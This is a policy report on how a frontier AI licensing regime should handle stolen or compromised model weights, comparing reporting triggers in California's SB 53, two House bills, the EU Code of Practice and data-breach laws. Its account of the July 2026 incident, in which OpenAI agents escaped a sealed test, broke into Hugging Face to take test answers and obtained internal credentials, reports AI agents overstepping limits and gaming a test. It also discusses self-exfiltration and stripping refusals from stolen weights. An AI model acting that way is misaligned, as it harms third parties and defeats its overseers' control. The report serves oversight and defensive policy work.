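# What a licensing regime should require after frontier AI model weights are stolen

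## Model weights, theft and licences

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights while the model works through enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the weights and some code to run them can operate the model. Frontier developers, the companies whose models match or come near the best, mostly keep the file to themselves. Their customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

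A training licence would be official permission to train a frontier model on certain conditions, and one obvious condition is that the developer keep the weights safe. What should the body that grants and withdraws licences require when the developer has failed, or may have failed, to do so? No general licensing regime for frontier training appears to be in force anywhere, so any answer has to draw on three sources of very different authority: laws that affect weight security but don't create a licence, proposals that nobody has enacted, and inference from other industries.

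### What a thief gets

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on the weights because they combine all the expensive inputs to a model, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival reproducing such a model from scratch has to pay for all these inputs again.

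Besides the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of output. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to work out from them. The hardware is still a real obstacle for a lone hacker, because the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, but it is not much of one for a government or for a company with a data centre.

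Anyone who holds stolen weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. The filters that screen questions and answers, the logs that staff review and the power to close a customer's account all depend on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the stolen file. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with a fairly small amount of further training. Developers do something similar to measure what a model is capable of. OpenAI (2026) reported that it ran its models with reduced refusals and without its production filters in an internal test of hacking ability.

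A developer cannot get stolen model weights back, and the thief's copy works as well as the original. The developer can change its passwords and fix the security flaw, but neither affects a copy on someone else's servers. Even if the thief hands over a disk or promises to delete the file, another copy may exist. A duty that begins after a theft therefore cannot undo it, but it can require warnings to the people the copy endangers and measures to make the next theft harder.

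### Theft and its neighbours

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of weights out of their secure storage. RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a developer that could lead to it, in nine categories that include unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. Some attacks are cheap, such as one using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Others need no ingenuity because the developer has left a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure.

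Unauthorised access is a weaker finding than theft. It means that an intruder reached a system from which the weights could be read, but the evidence does not settle whether a copy left. This report calls it a "suspected compromise". Most investigations probably start here, and some may never get further. The size of the weights helps the developer detect a theft, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of text. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Some thought a limit would be extremely useful and would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very costly.

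An attacker who tampers with model weights changes them in place, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour, which endangers the developer's own users. Unlike with theft, the developer can remedy this by taking the altered model offline and restoring a clean version, if it still has one that it trusts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers both theft and tampering by requiring large developers to publish how they prevent unauthorised "modification or transfer" of their weights (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

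An accidental leak can happen when somebody misconfigures a storage folder or a person with legitimate access passes the weights on. Once the weights are on a public site, the developer has lost control of them as completely as in any theft, and more people can get them.

In self-exfiltration, a model working as an agent with access to computers copies its own weights out. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act, already treats this as a form of insider threat. The worry was long hypothetical, but parts of it happened in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI models found a previously unknown flaw in the only software linking their sealed environment to the outside, and worked through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform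 that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the test answers from its database. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and accessed credentials tied to several internal systems.

The models seem to have been working towards a good score rather than an escape, and OpenAI's July statement reports no transfer of weights. But an agent that can take over part of a developer's cloud has already done much of what self-exfiltration would require. A licensing body would want to know which files those credentials could open.

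### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one until the new model imitates it. This does not involve copying the stronger model's weights, although it can superficially resemble theft and newspapers often call it that.

On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by AI companies based in China. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had drawn billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies recognised distillation as legitimate and useful in research, as Intelligence Community News reported in *NSA,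 FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but objected to how these companies were using it.

Distillation can cause some of the same harm as theft. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned in April that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. RAND lists distillation as an attack, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the weights themselves by querying the model. Listing it makes sense for a security team, which wants to consider every possible attack.

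It seems better for a licence to treat distillation separately from the theft of weights. Distillation produces an imitation, which may be much weaker than the original. It also has no clear moment of loss, since each query on its own can look like an ordinary customer's. The evidence is in account records rather than storage logs, and the developer can limit the damage by closing accounts, which does nothing against a stolen file. If a rule counted distillation as theft of weights, developers would constantly be reporting suspicious customers, and the regulator could overlook a report of weights that had actually been stolen.

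A rule about weights would also miss stolen know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its research ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Someone who has the weights can sometimes work out the methods that produced them.

### Attackers and security levels

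RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access logs, multifactor login, basic staff training |
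| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: the routine operations of leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
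| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a fully isolated network; eight layers |

The definitions are weaker than they might seem. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and for SL5 the wording weakens to "could plausibly be claimed to". RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

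RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed more about the higher levels, and were almost completely divided at the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also said explicitly that its lists were not a compliance regime. A licensing body can use the scale to specify which attackers a developer must be able to resist, which is much better than demanding "reasonable" security. It would have to write the actual requirements itself, and it should expect that a developer could meet them and still have its weights stolen.

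### What a training licence is

A licence requires a company to get an authority's approval before it acts, whereas most regulation lets the company act and punishes it if it breaks a rule. The developer of a frontier model would apply for a licence before a large training run and submit, among other things, a security plan for protecting the weights. Once the authority approved the plan, perhaps after changes, the developer would have to follow it as a condition of the licence.

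Licensing gives the authority two powers that fines do not. It can suspend the developer's licence, which stops training or use while investigators find out what happened. Suspension need not imply that the developer did anything wrong. The authority can also revoke the licence, which ends the permission, but neither measure affects a stolen copy of the weights.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raised licensing of "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI as one option, alongside a supervisory authority with power to sanction, but also expressed concern about overregulation. It named the rapid spread of models beyond their developers' safeguards as one of three reasons for regulating. Its many contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

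ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated proposal from a campaign group, went further and described three licences:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation). Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud companies running above 10^17 FLOP per second, with duties to track hardware and to know who their customers are.
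- An application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, automatic unless they significantly increase its capabilities.

A facility at the compute threshold would need 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover data centres far too small to train a frontier model in any practical time. Some of them could perhaps run a stolen one, and a duty to know one's customers might help against a thief who has to rent machines. ControlAI did not make that argument. Its regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue developers criminally, but these powers are for responding to breaches of the proposal's list of prohibited capabilities, and the proposal has no procedure for a developer whose model has been stolen.

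The laws in force stop short of licensing. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers the security of their weights, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation for departing from it. The framework resembles a security plan, but the developer writes it alone and no authority has to approve it. The EU's rules start at 10^25 FLOP. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, is similar to SB 53. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are closer to licensing because they require a security assessment and a filing from many services open to the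 public, but they govern the service and not the training run.

A government without a licensing law can still take a model out of use. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, until the company restored it with a filter against one technique for finding software flaws. This amounted to a suspension, but it concerned what the model could do, not the security of its weights.

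### Known leaks

RAND counted one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. It cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. LLaMA's weights appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had offered them to researchers, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies also deliberately published the weights of other models, so neither case is strong evidence of what would follow a theft from a developer that doesn't publish the weights of its best models.

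No theft of frontier weights from the leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The reports that California and the EU require go to government offices, not to the public, and companies have commercial reasons to say nothing more. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also reported that intrusions by the most persistent attackers mostly go undiscovered for years, so if a foreign intelligence service copied a model in 2025, its developer may not know yet.

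## Which events must be reported

A reporting rule needs a trigger, which is an event and a degree of certainty about it that together oblige the developer to tell the authorities. Months can pass between the first odd log entry and proof that somebody is running a stolen model, and existing laws and bills put the trigger at very different points in that period. California sets it so late that developers may never have to report stolen weights.

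### The injury condition in state law

Under SB 53, a frontier developer of any revenue must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law's text, in the AGORA archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), lists four kinds of incident. Only one mentions model weights. It covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury".

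A developer that knew all its model weights had been copied to a foreign server would therefore not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. It would then have to learn of the injury and connect it with the stolen copy, which would be hard without logs of what the copy does.

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If weights are stolen, the developer therefore doesn't have to warn anyone of an imminent danger until someone has been injured.

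The reporting rules cover purely financial harm even less. Suppose a thief uses a stolen model to empty bank accounts. Nobody is injured, so the weights clause does not apply. Another clause covers catastrophes costing more than $1 billion, but for cyberattacks and theft it requires that the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight", and here the thief was directing it. The developer would probably not have to report the incident, however large the losses.

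California's legislators wrote in their findings that timely reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". For weights, the injury condition works against that aim. A developer can still report a theft voluntarily. If the theft showed that a large developer had departed from its published security framework, the state could fine the developer even though nobody was required to report the theft.

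New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The paper argues that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm has followed, because if a law covers only disasters, the government learns little from the reports that it would not have known anyway.

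### Two bills without it

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, copies California's wording almost exactly but drops the requirement that someone be injured. It would cover unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, with no further condition. The developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also have emergency powers.

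Because access alone is enough to require a report, the bill covers many suspected compromises. But it does not define access, so it is unclear whether the bill applies when an intruder had a password to the weight store but left no sign of using it.

A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), goes further. Besides access and theft, it covers attempts at theft with a "credible prospect" of success, a model's own attempts to copy its weights out, and "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". Under that last clause, a developer would have to report once it had evidence of a theft, even if it had not concluded that a theft took place. It would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce, or less if the risk was imminent or ongoing.

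The same bill covers near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer avoided it only by luck. An example would be an intruder who reaches the weights but loses interest. The near-miss clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the intruder, although the clause on credible attempts still might.

This is the widest trigger of any AI instrument so far, and its breadth has drawbacks. The bill also makes certain capabilities reportable, including ones that could materially help attacks on important software or speed up AI research. Several current frontier models might meet those descriptions, so the office that needs to notice a theft would also receive reports about what new models can do. The number of reports is hard to predict because the Secretary would have 180 days to decide which developers and models the duty covers.

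### "Involvement" in the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", and a reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough to require a report. This seems to be the best of the reporting triggers because it requires neither injury nor proof.

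The duty applies if the developer suspects that the model's "involvement" led to the breach, directly or indirectly, and the five days run from when the developer becomes aware of that involvement. This wording fits a model that copies itself out or attacks someone else's network. It is hard to apply to an ordinary theft, where the model is what was stolen and did nothing to cause the breach.

The Code's glossary supports a wider reading. It defines exfiltration as access or transfer "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so the drafters evidently had outside thieves in mind as well. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in the light of its purpose. But the glossary gives way wherever the AI Act defines a term, and Article 3(49) of the Act defines "serious incident". The term means an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to one of the following:

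- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list does not include theft of weights. The Code's other reporting categories follow the Act closely, but its drafters seem to have added the cybersecurity breach themselves. One could argue that losing a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, but the developer still has its own copy, and a break-in at a storage server is hardly a malfunction of an AI system.

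Most signatories would probably report a theft anyway, if only to stay on good terms with the AI Office. A licence should not rely on this, because the problem is easy to fix. It could require licensees to report any unauthorised access to the weights or transfer of them, whether or not the model contributed to it.

The table leaves out New York and Illinois, whose definition is the same as California's.

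| Instrument | Event involving weights | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
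| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Access, modification or exfiltration | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Access, theft, credible attempts, evidence of exfiltration, some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation, each day counting separately |
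| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration, linked to the model's "involvement" | 5 days from awareness of the involvement | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Because fines accrue daily under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million under the first and $60 million under the second. The EU caps fines at a percentage of turnover, so a big company could pay far more, up to €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. However, the Commission would have to show a breach of the EU AI Act itself, and the definition in Article 3(49) makes that difficult for an ordinary theft of weights.

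### Where the bills stand

No federal bill on AI incident reporting had become law by early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was still a proposal at the start of November. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the summer, and it does not appear to have advanced since. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

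Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has sponsored the Secure AI Development Act, S.5061. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as introduced and describes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, a public model registry and incident databases. Incident reporting under the bill would be voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), so it has no reporting trigger to compare with the others.

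On September 29, Warner also tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked this way in September.

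Unless Congress passes these bills within weeks, they will lapse when its term ends. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the new majority would do about AI and suggested that the states might move faster than Congress.

A federal law could also narrow what developers have to report. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among a few congressional offices. The bill would override SB 53 and require registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. After safety advocates criticized it, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law and reconsider the risk thresholds. In October, three federal agencies published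 ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

### Two real intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. The case is useful because there is little dispute about what happened. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

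Arnold and Llerena compared these facts with the definition that the three states share and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

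They found reason to doubt that each condition was met. The agents may have been deceptive, or they may only have used every means available to finish the task. The public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so that condition was arguably met. Catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, because the agents' skill makes a disaster more feasible, but so do most improvements in AI to some degree.

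A developer's lawyers would have to settle several contested questions before they knew whether a report was due, even if a model that finds an unknown flaw, escapes and attacks a third party has arguably demonstrated more than an ordinary improvement. Arnold and Llerena say that incident reporting exists to produce the answers to such questions, so a law should not require the developer to have them first.

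The other instruments apply more clearly. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control of a model, whether or not it causes harm. It does not define the term, but an escape from a sealed environment seems a fair example. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. It excludes behaviour that a developer elicits "solely" through a test designed for the purpose, but this test was not designed to produce a break-in at another company. The EU Code's five-day duty, which suits weight theft poorly, fits this case well because its wording mentions cyberattacks and the models were undoubtedly involved.

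Axios reported that the agents had accessed credentials inside OpenAI. If any of those credentials opened a weight store, the incident might also count as a compromise of weights under the FRONTIER Act's clause on access. An outside agency could find out only by asking OpenAI. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

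In the other case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, according to a July 2024 report in the New York Times. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security.

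Almost none of the current definitions would change that outcome, because no weights were taken, nobody was injured and no model misbehaved. The EU Code's glossary extends exfiltration to "associated assets" of a model, which might include design details, but the Code's reporting duty would still face the problem of involvement.

It would be excessive for a licence to train to require a report of every stolen message. But in this case, the company seems to have been the wrong party to make the judgement. A company is poorly placed to decide that an intruder has no links to a foreign state, while an intelligence agency may already know the intruder from other attacks. Staff also paste passwords and server addresses into chat, so breaking into a messaging system can help an intruder reach the weights. A sensible rule might require a report when the intruder could have obtained anything that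 helps to open the weight store, and leave other stolen secrets to other laws.

### Half a model

Ambiguous cases are harder to draft rules for. Suppose a developer's best model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, for a total of two terabytes. A security engineer notices that one terabyte of data left the research network overnight for a rented server abroad. The data was encrypted, and the server no longer responds.

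Developers often store each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves the file and usually lowers the model's quality only slightly. A one-terabyte transfer could therefore contain all of a two-terabyte model. It could equally be training data, or a backup that somebody sent to the wrong place.

By Wednesday the engineers have ruled out a scheduled backup. They have also found that the transfer used the account of a researcher who was on holiday, and that the account could read the weights. They still don't know what was in the transfer.

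Under SB 53 and its two counterparts, the developer does not have to report anything on Monday or Wednesday. If the model turned up for sale a month later, the developer still would not have to report it unless someone had been injured.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Monday's facts are probably not enough for a reasonable belief. Wednesday's may be, at least for unauthorised access, and the report would then be due on Saturday. The deadline runs from when the developer learns *sufficient facts*, so the developer cannot delay it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. It can still delay the deadline by investigating slowly, because the period does not begin until it has learned those facts.

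If an unexplained transfer of a suspicious size is evidence of exfiltration, the AI Incident Reporting Act might apply from Monday, and a report would be due the following Monday. The Act's definition of model weights covers files "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of a model. A complete copy in one-byte form easily meets that definition. Half of the original file might not, and the developer would then have to rely on the clause about attempted theft. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 avoid this problem by defining a model weight as a single number.

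Whether the event must be reported would also depend on why the transfer stopped. If the thief's server crashed halfway through, the near-miss clause could apply because the developer was saved by luck. If the developer's own limit on outgoing data stopped the transfer, that clause does not apply, and the developer would have to assess whether the attempt had a credible prospect of success.

A cautious signatory of the EU Code would report by Saturday, five days after Monday's discovery. A less cautious one could argue that this deadline does not apply because, although it suspects a thief, it has no reason to think its model was involved.

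So the same facts create a duty to report that begins on Monday, on Wednesday or not at all. These differences don't indicate how dangerous the event was.

### Too many reports or too late

A broad reporting trigger produces false alarms. Reporting them takes up the developer's security staff when they are busiest, and an office that receives many false alarms may give a serious report too little attention. Each report also describes a weakness in the developer's defences, so the collected reports become worth stealing.

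While a report is delayed, the thief can already use the model, and other developers remain exposed to the same method of attack until somebody warns them. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs the developer and the regulator $100,000 between them, and that warning of a real theft a week earlier is worth $10 million. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft exceeds 1 per cent. The $10 million figure would have to be a huge overestimate to justify waiting until theft was more likely than not.

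The number of reports also depends on how many companies must report. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If 15 developers each raised one false alarm a month, the regulator would receive 180 a year, or three to four a week, which a specialist office could handle. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models may soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It seems better to keep the reporting trigger wide and raise the threshold for needing a licence than to cover hundreds of companies and let each wait to report until it is sure.

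A trigger based on belief also gives a developer a reason not to look for thefts. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive in risk assessment, where a company that must report only what its assessments uncover may carry out fewer of them. They propose a minimum standard for the assessments. The equivalent for weights would be a minimum standard of monitoring in the security plan, so that not knowing about a large transfer would itself breach the licence.

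A licence could also name observable facts that start the duty whatever the developer believes. No current instrument does this for weights, so the following list is only a suggestion:

- Data has left a system that holds weights, in an amount above a set fraction of the smallest usable copy of the model, and the developer cannot explain it within 24 hours.
- Someone without permission has obtained credentials that open the weight store, whether or not they used them.
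- Any part of the weights has turned up outside approved storage.

The measure of outgoing data would have to be a running total over some weeks, since a patient thief can send a file in small pieces. The fraction would need adjusting as compression improves, which is a reason to let the licensing body set it by regulation. Reasonable belief could remain as a backstop for events that nobody thought to list. Failed attempts that never came near the weights could go into a quarterly log, with no urgent notice. Large developers already send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of models about every three months, so such a log would not be an unfamiliar burden.

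The reporting duty would also have to cover others who hold the weights. SB 53, the two House bills and the EU Code all put it on the developer, but a cloud company may store a copy, and Warner's S.5061 would give the National Security Agency the weights of a new model at least 21 days before its release. The developer cannot report an intrusion that its host hasn't told it about. A licence could forbid developers to place weights with any company that had not agreed by contract to tell them of an intrusion within a day, but the NSA would need a separate rule.

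## How fast to report and what to say

A developer that must report a theft needs a deadline and a list of what to include. A warning is most useful on the first day, when the company knows least. Laws on data breaches and cyberattacks have long faced this problem, and they usually solve it with staged reporting, which requires a short early notice and then fuller reports as facts emerge.

### Five clocks

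The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the NIS2 directive of 2022 covers the cybersecurity of important services. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers sectors such as energy and water. A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, covers companies with publicly traded securities. China's measures apply to nearly anyone who runs a network.

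| Rules | The clock starts when the company | First notice | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | becomes aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours | In instalments, without undue delay | Data protection authority |
| NIS2, Article 23 | becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that | National incident response team or other authority |
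| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | When substantial new facts emerge | CISA |
| SEC rule | decides that the incident is material | 4 business days | Amendment when missing facts become available | The public |
| China's 2025 measures | detects the incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for others | Full account within 30 days of the end of the response | Regulators, and in some cases the police |

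A company has some influence over when these clocks start. The SEC's four days run from the company's decision that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but that could still take weeks. Also, no clock starts until somebody notices the incident. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) recount in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* how criminals collected 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American retailer, over several months in 2014. The company apparently learned of it only when a journalist published the story.

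Under the GDPR, the notice must describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the company's response. A company that misses the deadline must give its reasons, and it need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A theft of weights would fall under this law only if it exposed personal data, which it might, since models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. But that exposure has little to do with what makes the theft dangerous.

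NIS2 fits better because an incident can count as significant if it could cause severe disruption or financial loss, so a company does not have to wait for harm before reporting. The company states in its 24-hour warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. At 72 hours it adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces that would help others recognise the attack, and it gives the likely root cause in the final report. However, the directive covers only listed kinds of business, so a developer may fall outside it unless it also runs, for example, a cloud service.

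The EU may soon change the GDPR's breach-reporting rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, kept the higher threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. The Council agreed on its negotiating position in October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

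CIRCIA does not yet require anyone to report incidents. CISA, which must write the detailed rule, missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The Act covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the final rule extends to frontier developers, perhaps as part of the information technology sector, it could create the first general federal duty to report stolen weights.

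China's deadlines are the shortest. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) lists deadlines of one hour and four hours. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) describes a 30-minute limit for the most critical events, but that limit seems to apply to the agency that receives a report and must forward it to higher authorities. According to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the most serious incidents include theft of "important data" that poses a particularly serious threat to national security. If the authorities treat model weights as data of this kind, a Chinese developer might have to report a theft while it knows little more than that an alarm went off.

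### Who could use a warning

Data-breach laws exist mainly so that victims can protect themselves. Someone told that their card number has been stolen can cancel the card, and someone told that their identity number has leaked can freeze their credit file. A developer can't notify the victims of a stolen model, because nobody knows who they will be. If the developer told the whole public about the theft, most people could do nothing about it.

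Some of the people at risk are easier to identify. Other developers can check their own logs for the same intruder. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run its own copy on widely used programs so that their maintainers can fix flaws before the thief exploits them. This is probably the nearest equivalent to a credit freeze, and it helps more the sooner it starts. If the model is unusually capable in biology, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers.

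These groups need a confidential message rather than a public announcement, and it should come from somebody who knows how to reach them, which is a job for an authority. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, described the aim of incident reporting as "one organization's detection is another's protection". That aim applies almost as well to a stolen model. Authorities can also do things a developer cannot, such as comparing the attack with classified intelligence or asking a foreign police force to seize a server.

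Investors need to know about losses that could affect the value of their shares, and a theft of weights could be such a loss, especially for a company whose main asset is one model. But a theft's importance to investors is a poor guide to its danger. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, less than a thousandth of the roughly $350 billion in revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. A large company could reasonably conclude that the theft of a dangerous model was immaterial to its shareholders, and a privately held developer would not have to make that assessment at all.

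Public notice is also supposed to make companies more careful, because they want to avoid embarrassment. This could in principle work for weights, and researchers have tested whether it does for ordinary data breaches.

### Evidence from data breaches

The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted notification laws at different times in that period, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with changes elsewhere, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

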